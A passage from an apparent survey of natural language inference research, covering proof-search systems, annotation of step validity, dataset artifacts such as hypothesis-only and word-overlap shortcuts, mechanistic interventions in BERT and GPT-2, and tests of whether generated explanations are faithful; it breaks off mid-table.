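Search made a clearer difference to the validity of individual steps. Yang and colleagues checked 100 steps from each program by hand and found 43% valid for EntailmentWriter, 65% for their stepwise generator and 77% for the full system, NLProofS. Its proofs averaged about 2.9 steps, so if errors were independent, slightly more than half of them would contain an invalid step.

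The researchers also tested which component limited the system. When they added every correct next step to the generator's candidates, the share of complete proofs on the development set rose from 37.1% to 66.3%. When they instead made the verifier give the highest score to every step in the annotators' tree, the share rose by only 0.8 points from 37.1%, because the verifier can only score steps that the generator writes.

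### Reading a label off two proofs

The same search procedure can also produce a label. In RuleTaker, a statement may be provable, disprovable or neither. NLProofS searches for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation, and a small linear classifier then uses the two proof scores to choose one of the three labels. The classifier can learn to choose "neither" when both scores are low, so the system does not have to establish that no proof exists.

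Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version | Correct answers | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Without the generator's score | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Without the verifier's score | 67.0% | 91.4% |
| Without search | 64.3% | 84.2% |

Without the verifier's score, the system still found the right proof for more than 92% of the statements that had one, but it gave the right answer for only about half of them. The generator was trained only on valid steps, so it learned to give high likelihoods to good proofs but not to give low ones to bad proofs. This makes the scores for a statement and its negation hard to tell apart.

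In this set-up, the label depends on the proofs only through two numbers. Under the minimum rule, each number reflects the score of a proof's weakest step. Another step's score can change without affecting the label, as long as it stays above that minimum. A proof with quite different content but the same score would also give the same label.

A system can also sometimes score well without anything like a proof. Yang and colleagues tested whether NLProofS could tell EntailmentBank's real hypotheses from hypotheses that belonged to other questions. On the distractor task, it scored the real hypothesis above a mismatched one about 91% of the time. But a plain RoBERTa classifier trained directly on this task was almost perfect, because the mismatched hypotheses shared few words with the facts. Counting shared words, as the counting classifier does, would therefore also have worked very well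 here.

### One accepted tree among several good ones

The percentages for complete proofs understate how many good proofs a program finds. In the example about eruptions, the program combined the facts about ash clouds and blocked sunlight, then added the fact about plants. It could just as well have combined "Ash blocks sunlight" with "Plants need sunlight to grow" to conclude that ash stops plants from growing, and added the eruptions last. EntailmentBank's scoring gives credit for a step only if it combines the same sentences as the corresponding step in the annotators' tree. If the annotators' tree starts with eruptions, the other proof gets full marks for choosing facts but none for its steps, and counts as a failure overall.

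Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and rely more on the measure that compares only the chosen facts, since alternative trees often share them. By that measure, NLProofS chose exactly the right facts for 58.8% of the distractor questions. The strict scoring penalizes long proofs most, because the same argument can be arranged in more ways.

Training can build in the same bias. *SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries steps and learns from rewards. A step receives 1 if it matches the annotators' tree, −0.5 if it is left out of the finished proof, and −1 otherwise. Both steps of the alternative proof about eruptions would receive −1. SEER improved on the strongest earlier program by 1.0 to 1.7 points across EntailmentBank's three tasks, but such a model must partly be learning the annotators' preferred order.

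In *Natural Logic at the Core*, Shi, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead base the reward on logical relations between expressions. For example, "sunflower" entails "flower", while "sunflower" and "rose" exclude each other. Their program works out the relation between a step's premises and its conclusion, and rewards the step accordingly. They report significant improvements on EntailmentBank. In principle, this reward can favour a valid step that the annotators did not write.

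Large language models now do much of this work, though they still benefit from fine-tuning. *From Sentences to Proof Trees* (Gupta, 2026) compared fine-tuning with many prompting strategies on EntailmentBank, and the fine-tuned model beat all of them. Fine-tuning also teaches a model how EntailmentBank's annotators build trees, so better reasoning may not explain its entire lead.

Search with a language model now finds correct proofs for nearly all puzzles that state all their facts and rules. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) starts from a given fact, has the model select rules that apply to it, and derives one conclusion at a time. The program stores each conclusion so that later branches can use it, and backs up when a branch leads nowhere. Because a correct label doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, He and Roy checked the proofs by hand, accepting any proof whose steps were all valid, however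 the steps were arranged. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the program produced correct proofs for 95.6% of the examples across five datasets, compared with 72.0% when the same model wrote out its reasoning before answering, without the search. The method assumes that someone has supplied every premise, but everyday sentence pairs leave most of theirs unstated.

### Agreeing on a valid step

Checking by hand only helps if people agree about what follows from what. *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) looks at two earlier datasets whose annotators judged, without detailed rules, whether the reasoning in a step "goes wrong". Two annotators agreed on 70% of the steps in one dataset and 61% in the other, probably because some people demand strict deduction while others accept a reasonable everyday inference,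 and the question doesn't say which is wanted.

To fix this, they split the question into parts. Annotators scored each premise in a step from 1 to 5 on whether it is relevant, is true and adds anything to the other premises. They then scored whether the premises together are sufficient for the conclusion. More than thirty rules link these scores, and a step counts as valid if it scores at least 4 for sufficiency.

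One of their examples is the claim that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The proposed premises were that one way the canyon changed was by becoming wider, that erosion can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three are true and relevant, so a quick reader might well accept the step. The step scored 2 because no premise connects erosion with this widening and the third premise is redundant.

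With these rules, agreement rose to 79%. The improvement is clearer in Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. It rose from 0.34 for the better of the earlier datasets to 0.53. Four of the paper's authors did the marking after working out the rules together, so some of the agreement may come from their shared training. Even so, they disagreed on about one step in five before discussing the cases, so small differences between hand-checked programs should be read cautiously.

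The resulting dataset, RDTE, contains about 1,000 steps that ChatGPT and GPT-4 proposed during proof search. Only 27% of them passed, and almost half had an irrelevant premise. On science questions, GPT-4 with the annotators' rules in its prompt accepted 90% of the valid steps, but only 55% of the steps it accepted were valid. A small RoBERTa model that Weir and colleagues trained on GPT-4's judgements accepted only 57% of the valid steps, but 68% of the steps it accepted were valid. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but their errors suggest that verifiers like the one in NLProofS may also accept bad steps. The bad steps in that verifier's training data had a missing, swapped or copied sentence, which is a more obvious flaw than the one in the canyon step.

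Better verifiers improve the search. Weir and colleagues put their trained models into TreeWise, a program that starts from the hypothesis and repeatedly breaks it down into simpler claims until it finds support for them in a collection of texts. Its accuracy on EntailmentBank's questions rose from 72.8% to 79.2%, and the quality of its trees, again measured by the weakest step, rose from 71.6 to 75.2 out of 100. GPT-4 assigned those quality scores and had also supplied the judgements used in training, so the gain in quality may be overstated.

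A strict checker also limits what a program can explain. For the science questions, where the annotators checked whether the premises were true, no argument for a wrong answer passed. This is desirable in a proof checker, but a search that accepts only true facts and valid steps will find no proof that explains a classifier's wrong label, even if the cause of the error is simple.

### Proofs for everyday sentence pairs

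An SNLI pair comes without supporting facts, so the program by Ghosal and colleagues has to find its own. It works as follows:

1. It groups related nouns from the premise and hypothesis, such as "dog" with "animal", and uses them to retrieve sentences from two collections of everyday facts.
2. It combines the premise with each fact to make a new sentence. It keeps the fact only if the new sentence is closer to the hypothesis than the premise was, and if a separate RoBERTa classifier says that the new sentence entails the hypothesis. A standard measure of sentence similarity determines what is closer.
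3. It goes through the remaining facts, most promising first. At each one, it combines the current sentence with the fact and also writes a further sentence that should follow from the result. It keeps whichever of the two is closer to the hypothesis, provided that this improves on the best sentence so far.
4. It adds the hypothesis as the last line.

The models that write the sentences don't receive the hypothesis, so they can't copy from it. But the hypothesis guides every choice between their outputs. Unlike NLProofS, the program never goes back to replace a weak step.

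The second-stage classifier examines the premise combined with one fact, not the sentence that the search finally reaches, so the last line of the proof is never checked. In the frisbee proof, the unchecked step turns "jumping for" into "playing with". The program also adds the hypothesis regardless of what comes before it. If no fact passes the filter, the "proof" is just the premise followed by the hypothesis, so the program's returning a proof is not evidence of entailment.

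The filter is also poor at removing unnecessary facts. In one case the premise describes a professional swimmer who surfaces and grabs the hand of someone helping him back to land, and the hypothesis is "A person is swimming". The proof cites the fact that a hand is part of the arm. Presumably this fact passed because the premise already supports the hypothesis, and adding an irrelevant fact doesn't change that. The filter tests whether the hypothesis follows with the fact, but not whether it would follow without it. The same problem would remain if the filter used the classifier whose label we wanted to explain.

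Ghosal and colleagues had graduate students rate proofs for 500 SNLI pairs. They compared the program with a simpler version that uses no outside facts, and with Entailer, an earlier system by Tafjord and colleagues. All scores are out of 100:

| Program | Correctness | Minimality | Useful facts | Hypothesis follows from premise and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with facts | 84.66 | 74.66 | 45.18 | 82.54 |
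| Search without facts | 69.45 | 75.32 | – | – |
| Entailer | 74.23 | 72.66 | 31.81 | 77.27 |

The facts clearly help, although more than half of those cited were of no use. The 84.66% correct is an average grade, not the share of correct proofs. A proof with two intermediate sentences has three links. It got 3 points if all of them held, 2 if only the last failed, 1 if only the first held, and 0 if the first failed. An average of 84.66% could mean that 85% of such proofs were fully correct and the rest scored 0, or that only 54% were fully correct and all the others failed at the last link, which the program doesn't check.

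People had already labeled all 500 pairs as entailment in SNLI, so the raters were judging whether the program can justify a human label, not a classifier's decision. The ratings also don't show what the program writes when a classifier wrongly labels a neutral pair as entailment.

Ghosal and colleagues used classifiers to test whether the generated sentences make useful training data. Their model wrote sentences meant to follow from SNLI premises, contradict them or do neither, and they added the resulting pairs to small samples of MNLI, another large NLI dataset. With these additions, a RoBERTa classifier trained on 1% of MNLI improved from 84.47 to 85.22 on the MNLI test, and one trained on 10% improved from 87.44 to 88.48.

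On MED, a dataset about moving between general and specific terms, the gains were 1.3 to 2.9 points. The model that wrote the sentences had been trained on SNLI and MED, so the extra pairs may simply have passed on some of what those datasets contain. Adding the same number of original pairs would have been a useful comparison. The improvement was also uneven. With 1% of MNLI, the score on a set of Boolean reasoning problems fell from 63.82 to 50.72. The added examples were single labeled pairs, so the classifier never had to work through a chain of steps to reach its answer.

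## What does an entailment classifier compute inside?

A transformer classifier splits the premise and hypothesis into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between positions, and every position gets a new vector. BERT, a pretrained transformer that much of this research uses, has 12 layers in its base version. After the last layer, the vector at the first position determines the three scores. This process produces no intermediate sentences, unlike a written proof, which moves one sentence at a time and can use only what earlier lines have established at each step.

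For the frisbee pair, one such forward pass could link "dog" with "animal", "frisbee" with "plastic toy" and "snow" with "cold weather" in the same layer. It would not need to form the proof's first intermediate conclusion, that a dog is jumping for a plastic toy in the snow. Standard training rewards only the right label, regardless of how the model computes it.

A transformer can carry out a proof. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved simple logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts about Alice, such as "Alice is smart", and rules, such as "If smart, evil", and the task is to decide whether another statement follows. The first layer puts the text into a usable format. Later layers apply the rules to the facts established so far and add the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues proved that *n* layers are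 enough for proofs up to *n* − 2 steps deep, so the 12-layer version can handle proofs of up to ten steps.

Even this network computes more than a proof contains. A layer derives the conclusions the rules allow, including ones irrelevant to the question. If the statement has two proofs of suitable depth, the network completes both.

Training can produce similar behaviour. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a network that learned a symbolic multi-step task and climbs a tree one level per layer. But that task was designed around trees, and a network trained on ordinary NLI data can use much simpler methods.

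### Predicting the label without the premise

Two groups trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. Entailment depends on the premise, so such a classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right for 34.3% of SNLI's test set. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*) got 67.0% with a program that looks only at single words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*) got 69.0% with a recurrent network, and also beat the most-common-label guess on five of the nine other datasets they tried.

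The way crowd workers wrote the hypotheses left clues to the label. To contradict a caption, they often added a negation or said that someone was sleeping. To write a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or an adjective that the caption didn't mention, which made neutral hypotheses longer. For entailment they generalised, so "animal" and "outdoors" are strong clues to that label. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged this, since their example describes two dogs running through a field as "There are animals outdoors".

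To test whether full classifiers use these clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only program had labeled correctly, and hard pairs, which it hadn't. Three leading classifiers of the time, all with access to the premise, scored 92% to 93% on the easy SNLI pairs and 69% to 73% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that the classifiers rely heavily on the clues, which is plausible, although the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons too. But the three classifiers must also have used the premise a good deal, because a classifier relying only on the same clues would have scored near zero on the hard pairs.

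In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the hypothesis is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". A proof of the contradiction would rely on the fact that people who sell things take money for them. But a classifier might return "contradiction" only because the hypothesis contains "not". The proof would then misdescribe the classifier's decision from its first line, because the premise did not affect the label.

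*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data written by language models instead of crowd workers. Classifiers trained on one model's data did better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that data from different models shares patterns that are less common in SNLI.

Researchers are still finding these clues in SNLI and training against them. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to identify pairs whose labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone, and reduces their weight in training. The hypothesis-only model was most confident about contradictions, where its top clues were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". Removing the correction lowered the main classifier's accuracy on SNLI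 by 0.2 points, so if the correction did reduce reliance on the hypothesis, it had little effect on ordinary test accuracy.

### Word overlap

Some real classifiers resemble the counting classifier, which labels by shared words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers learn to answer "entailment" whenever all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. In MNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support this rule and 261 contradict it. They also considered two narrower rules: that a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words, and that it entails any complete phrase or clause within it.

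Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs built from templates. The word-overlap rule predicts "entailment" for all of them, and the narrower rules do so for some, but only half the pairs are entailments. For example:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | entailment |
| The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | not entailment |
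| The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | not entailment |
| If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | not entailment |

McCoy and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84.1% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four nearly always got the entailment pairs right. Their accuracy on the non-entailment pairs was mostly below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT did somewhat better on certain templates, but it scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so their mistakes probably have a different source.

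The failure came largely from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score barely moved (84.4%). But when the added data left out passive-sentence pairs whose correct label was entailment, BERT got every such pair wrong, probably because all the passives it had seen in the added data were non-entailments. So two copies of one network can have almost equal MNLI scores and still reach their labels in different ways.

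### Hypotheses that a model already accepts

A large language model can label pairs from a prompt with a few examples, without training on an NLI dataset. It therefore needn't learn SNLI's clues, but it has memorized a great deal of text. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether that memory affects the label. They asked three models whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving the premise. Then they replaced the premises with random ones about the same people or things. In one original pair, the premise is that George Bush was governor of Texas, and the hypothesis is that he was a politician from Texas. The altered premise is only that he resided in Texas, which doesn't entail that he was a politician.

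Almost none of the altered pairs are entailments (a hand check found 9.6% that were, by accident). Yet all three models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had already called the hypothesis true:

| Model | Increase in false "entailment" labels | Score when memory favours the right label | Score when memory favours the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.9 times | 65.5 | 8.1 |
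| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 times | 79.1 | 31.5 |

The last two columns give scores on the original pairs, where guessing scores 0 and perfect labels score 100. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and the hypothesis is well known, so memory helps. If we reverse the pair, the new hypothesis, "Google bought YouTube", is also well known but doesn't follow, since a company can own something it never bought.

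Changing the names gives more direct evidence. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference holds for any exporter and product. When McKenna and colleagues substituted other common names of the same type, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%, while with rare names it fell only to 66.5%. Telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference.

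These models are several generations old, and the size of the effect may be different today. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this bias comes from pretraining, whereas hypothesis-only clues come from the NLI dataset, so a better NLI dataset would remove those clues but not necessarily the bias. The familiarity of a hypothesis, like a count of shared words, has no natural place in a proof.

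### Half of an argument

Some inferences have a structure simple enough to look for in a classifier. "I have brown sugar" entails "I have sugar", because brown sugar is a kind of sugar. Negation reverses the direction, so "I do not have any sugar" entails "I do not have any brown sugar". The correct label depends on the relation between the two terms and on whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses it, a property linguists call monotonicity.

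Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, measured how much classifiers respond to each. They made some edits that change the correct label and others that leave it alone, and recorded the average change in the prediction. A good classifier should respond strongly to the first kind and hardly at all to the second. When they edited the pair of words, three of their eight classifiers gave these results:

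| Classifier | Effect when the correct label stays the same | Effect when the correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI | 0.341 | 0.350 |
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI | 0.343 | 0.613 |
| RoBERTa, trained on MNLI and then HELP | 0.276 | 0.754 |

BERT responded almost equally to relevant and irrelevant edits. RoBERTa distinguished between them, and did so better after further training on HELP, a small dataset about monotonicity.

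However, the RoBERTa trained only on MNLI was the least sensitive of all eight classifiers to edits in the surrounding sentence that should have reversed the label. Rozanova and colleagues suspect that it predicts "entailment" whenever the premise has the narrower word and the hypothesis the broader one, regardless of the rest of the sentence. A proof for the brown sugar pair needs both the relation between the words and the reversal, but this classifier seems to compute only the relation.

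It still scored 93.1% on SNLI, with contradiction and neutral merged into one label. The version trained on HELP was among the most sensitive to context but scored only 73.8%. The higher-scoring classifier was the worse match for a correct argument. Rozanova and colleagues suggest that discouraging shortcuts may itself lower benchmark scores.

### Swapping an intermediate result

Editing the input shows which changes affect the label, but not whether the network computes an intermediate result. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, looked for such a result. Their dataset, MoNLI, has 2,678 sentence pairs that differ by one word, and 1,202 of them contain "not". A BERT trained on SNLI got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right and 2.2% of those with it, so it almost always treated negated sentences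 as if the "not" were absent. After further training on some negated pairs, it got 90.0% right on negated pairs involving new words, and its accuracy on SNLI barely fell.

The improved BERT behaves as if it followed a short algorithm:

1. Find the relation between the two differing words, either narrower to broader or broader to narrower.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse it.
3. Answer "entailment" if the result is narrower to broader, and "neutral" otherwise.

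If BERT works this way, some vector inside it should hold the result of step 1, and the rest of the network should use that vector. A common way to look for such a vector is to train a *probe*, a small separate classifier, to predict the relation from a vector. Geiger and colleagues' probes succeeded at 34 of the 36 places they examined. But a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

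They therefore turned to interchange interventions, which copy a vector from one forward pass into another. Consider two sentence pairs, in which the differing words come from their paper and the rest is invented. In the first pair, "The park does not have trees" entails "The park does not have elms". In the second, "The pugs are asleep" entails "The dogs are asleep". We run BERT on the second pair and save the third-layer vector at "dogs". Then we run BERT on the first pair, replace the third-layer vector at "elms" with the saved one, and run the remaining layers.

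| Run | Relation from step 1 | Contains "not"? | Label from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and elms | broader to narrower | yes | entailment |
| Pugs and dogs | narrower to broader | no | entailment |
| Trees and elms, with the relation from pugs and dogs | narrower to broader | yes | neutral |

If the vector holds the relation between the words, BERT should now output "neutral". This is a demanding prediction because both pairs originally have the label "entailment", so the label would stay the same if the copied vector carried only the final answer. Copying the vector is like overwriting the intermediate line in Wang and colleagues' arithmetic example, except that the intermediate result here is a vector that nobody can read directly.

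Geiger and colleagues did this for every ordered pair of examples in MoNLI, about 7 million swaps, at the place that looked most promising in a smaller trial. They then searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the label the algorithm predicts. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. Random effects would almost never produce a group larger than 20, so BERT seems to store and use the relation for these examples. Still, the largest group is under 4% of the dataset and covers only 13 of the 69 narrower words.

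The true extent may well be greater, because the search for groups was not exhaustive and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences. But the experiment doesn't establish how BERT arrives at its labels for most of MoNLI, where they are also usually right.

### From one relation to a whole tree

A year later, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to sentences with several quantifiers and negations. In one pair, the premise is "every baker eats no bread" and the hypothesis, "no angry baker eats no bread," is labeled a contradiction. An algorithm can work out such labels by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, and finally the two sentences. This tree of comparisons is the closest this research comes to a multi-step proof. BERT labeled 88% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 46% for a recurrent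 network.

For almost every comparison in the tree, the researchers found a sizeable set of pairs on which BERT stored the result and used it as the algorithm would. The sets were much smaller for the recurrent network. For the comparison between the objects of the two sentences (such as "stale bread" and "bread"), the best match placed the result in BERT's fourth layer. Probes again found the information almost everywhere, but swaps showed that only a few places affected the label.

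This is good evidence that a classifier can form intermediate results, but three features of the study limit what it implies for proofs. The researchers tested each comparison separately, so they did not show that BERT carries out the whole tree on any one pair. They also used only pairs that BERT had labeled correctly, which leaves its errors unexplained. And they had trained BERT to predict the relations between matching phrases as well as between whole sentences, which is training an ordinary NLI classifier does not get.

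*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) proposes using interchange interventions during training to teach BERT to represent the phrase relations it had learned only in part. Researchers then know in advance which intermediate results to look for and where in the model.

### Trees in attention, and a circuit for syllogisms

Researchers can also look for a proof in a model's attention weights, which record how strongly each position draws on the others. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, used these weights to predict which statements a correct proof needs and how high each stands in the proof tree. They scored the predictions on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means no better than predictions from an untrained network's attention.

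They first fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to find the *k*th smallest of 16 numbers. Lower layers attended to the *k* smallest numbers and upper layers to the answer. Across the values of *k* they tested, the scores were 77 to 94 for finding the relevant numbers and 88 to 98 for placing them in the tree. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 couldn't do the task and its scores were far lower.

On ProofWriter's puzzles, the attention of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA also contained information about the proof. Removing the attention heads that the method identified reduced accuracy significantly, so those heads contribute to the answers. However, Hou and colleagues kept only puzzles whose proofs have at most one level of inference, and dropped every puzzle with more than one annotated proof. These simplifications are reasonable, but they exclude long chains and the cases where we would most want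 to know which of several proofs the model followed. Attention also shows where information came from but not what the model inferred from it.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) examines a single inference in more detail. The correct next term after "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" is C. In GPT-2 Medium, early layers favour B because the model tends to repeat the earlier "All A are B". Other heads detect that B occurs twice, and one in particular lowers the score for B. Further heads carry information about the terms to the end of the text, where C scores highest.

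To check this account, the researchers replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads with averages, and performance fell. When they instead did this to all the other heads, the circuit alone preserved performance. These tests apply the removal and sufficiency conditions for a faithful proof to parts of the network rather than to reasons in a text.

The written step for this syllogism would be "All A are B, and all B are C, so all A are C." The circuit reaches the same answer largely by suppressing the repeated term, B. A rule that only suppressed the repeated term would also give C after "All A are B. All C are B", where "All A are C" doesn't follow. Kim and colleagues accordingly describe the mechanism as transferable between kinds of syllogism, but not as an abstract logical rule. When they replaced the letters with words, as in "All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary, but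 heads that encode world knowledge also affected the result. They found similar suppression in Llama and Qwen models, though the work was divided in a more complicated way in larger models.

### Near-perfect scores without the algorithm

The logic puzzles of Zhang and colleagues show why high accuracy is poor evidence of proof-like reasoning. After establishing that suitable weights exist, they trained an ordinary BERT to see whether training would find them. They generated some puzzles "rules first", picking facts and rules at random and working out what follows. They generated others "labels first", deciding at random which statements are true and then picking facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce every puzzle in the space, and the correct way to solve a puzzle is the same for both. The table gives BERT's accuracy by the number of steps a puzzle needs.

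| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

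A network that had learned the procedure would have done equally well on both kinds of puzzle. A shortage of layers can't explain the results either, since 12 layers are enough for ten steps. In the fourth row, accuracy even improves from two steps to six, which is hard to reconcile with a program that works through a proof and sometimes runs out of layers. Training on both kinds of puzzle removed the problem, but a small change to one of the generators brought it back.

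Zhang and colleagues argue that BERT learned statistical features of the puzzles, such as the number of rules. More rules make more statements provable, so in the rules-first data, a statement in a puzzle with over 40 rules is more likely to be true than false. Unlike the patterns created by crowd workers' habits, this correlation follows from logic itself, and there are too many such features to remove them all.

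Larger models may learn the procedure better than BERT did. But the same doubt applies whenever we infer a model's reasoning from its score on puzzles like those it trained on. It also applies to Geiger and colleagues' findings, because a network that uses an intermediate result on one group of sentences may not use it on another.

### What a proof would have to match

For the frisbee proof to be faithful to a transformer, the network must have an internal state for each reason the proof cites, and its label must depend on those states as the proof implies. If we replaced the state for "snow" and "cold weather" with one from a pair about sun and cold weather, the label should change to neutral. The network could establish that snow goes with cold weather without ever representing the proof's sentence "A dog is jumping for a plastic toy in cold weather". It could also make the proof's three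 substitutions in any order or all at once. In a proof where one step builds on another, though, changing the earlier state should also change the later one.

Even if every state a proof predicts is present in the network, the proof omits something decisive if word overlap or a remembered hypothesis could have produced the label by itself. The most direct test available is to switch off everything outside the proposed mechanism, as Kim and colleagues did.

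Nobody in these studies ran such a check on an ordinary SNLI pair with a proof several steps long. Interchange interventions need a precise guess about what the intermediate results are and where in the classifier they might be. That is manageable when two sentences differ by one word or match position by position, but much harder for the step from "jumping for" to "playing with", or for an added fact that appears in neither sentence. The work is also slow, since for the sentences with several quantifiers, Geiger and colleagues tested 14 intermediate results in 11 layers. Each combination took over an hour, for a total of about 177 hours of computing for one classifier.

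A successful swap is strong evidence for one step on the examples tested, but a failed swap is weaker evidence against it because the network may store the same information elsewhere.

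## Do explanations written beside a label reflect what decided it?

Having a model write an explanation beside its label is much easier than looking inside the model for the steps of a proof. The explanation may be post-hoc, meaning it played no part in computing the label, but it could still be faithful, just as people can truthfully report afterwards why they made a decision. To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers usually change the input and check whether the label and the explanation change together, without looking inside the model.

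*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) defines a measure of faithfulness as a function of the input, the label, the explanation and the model. Early evaluations left out the model and scored a generated explanation by the words and phrases it shared with a human one, most often with the BLEU formula. Hase, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) that if a model wrongly labels an entailment pair as neutral, BLEU scores an explanation of why the pair is an entailment higher.

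### Four ways to train a model to explain its label

Hase and colleagues compared four ways of training T5, the text-to-text model that NLProofS also uses, on e-SNLI's labels and human explanations. In the joint setups, one network learns both to choose labels and to write explanations. In the separate setups, one network writes the explanation, and another reads it with the two sentences before choosing a label. The network writes the explanation either from the two sentences alone, which they call reasoning, or from the sentences and a label to justify, which they call rationalizing.

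| Setup | Input for the explanation | Input for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | premise and hypothesis | premise and hypothesis |
| Joint rationalizing | premise, hypothesis and the model's label | premise and hypothesis |
| Separate reasoning | premise and hypothesis | premise, hypothesis and explanation |
| Separate rationalizing | premise, hypothesis and each possible label in turn | premise, hypothesis and each of the three explanations in turn |

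In the separate rationalizing setup, the program writes one explanation for each label and picks the label whose explanation the second network scores highest. In the joint setups, a trained model would return the same label if it wrote no explanation. All four setups learn to write explanations by imitating human justifications, and this training doesn't reward them for describing how the network chose the label.

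To compare the setups, Hase and colleagues trained another T5 model as an observer to predict the first model's label with and without the explanation. An explanation could help just by revealing the label, as nearly all of e-SNLI's human explanations do. So they split the explanations by whether they revealed the label on their own, measured the observer's gain in accuracy for each group, and averaged the two gains. On SNLI, the average gain was 6.7 points for separate rationalizing, 4.3 for joint rationalizing, 0.6 for separate reasoning and −15.8 for joint reasoning. For human explanations of human labels, it was 4.3 points.

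Joint reasoning did badly because the explanations that didn't give away the label tended to mislead the observer. Presumably, when a network writes an explanation without a label to justify, the explanation sometimes supports a different label from the one the network predicts. The two rationalizing setups appear to do about as well as people, but their margins of error exceed four points because nearly all their explanations give away the label, and the few that don't make up half the score.

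The score can also be higher for explanations that are unfaithful by design. Sia and colleagues computed it for a different model and got 0.047 when the explanation generator received the premise, hypothesis and label, but 0.068 when it received only the label. A generator with no access to the sentences can't describe why a classifier labelled them as it did. Human ratings don't solve the problem either. Hase and colleagues found that crowd workers' ratings depended most on whether an explanation revealed the label, and had little to do with the adjusted score.

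### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested all four setups more directly. Their counterfactual test inserts a word or short phrase into the premise or hypothesis. If the label changes and the new explanation includes none of the inserted words, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

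In one of their examples, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral" and sensibly explains, "Not all men are tall". When the test adds "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, the model changes its answer to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But its new explanation is "A man is not a tall person". This is false, and it can't account for the change, because the hypothesis already described a tall person when the answer was "neutral". An explanation that contrasted black with blue would have passed the test.

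Atanasova and colleagues generated insertions in two ways. They put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and they trained a second T5 model to propose insertions that would lead to a chosen label. With each method, they tried four positions in a pair and four candidates at each position. The table combines the results of both methods on the e-SNLI test set.

| Setup | Pairs whose label changed | Explanation omitted the insertion, as a share of those | As a share of all pairs |
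|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 65.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |
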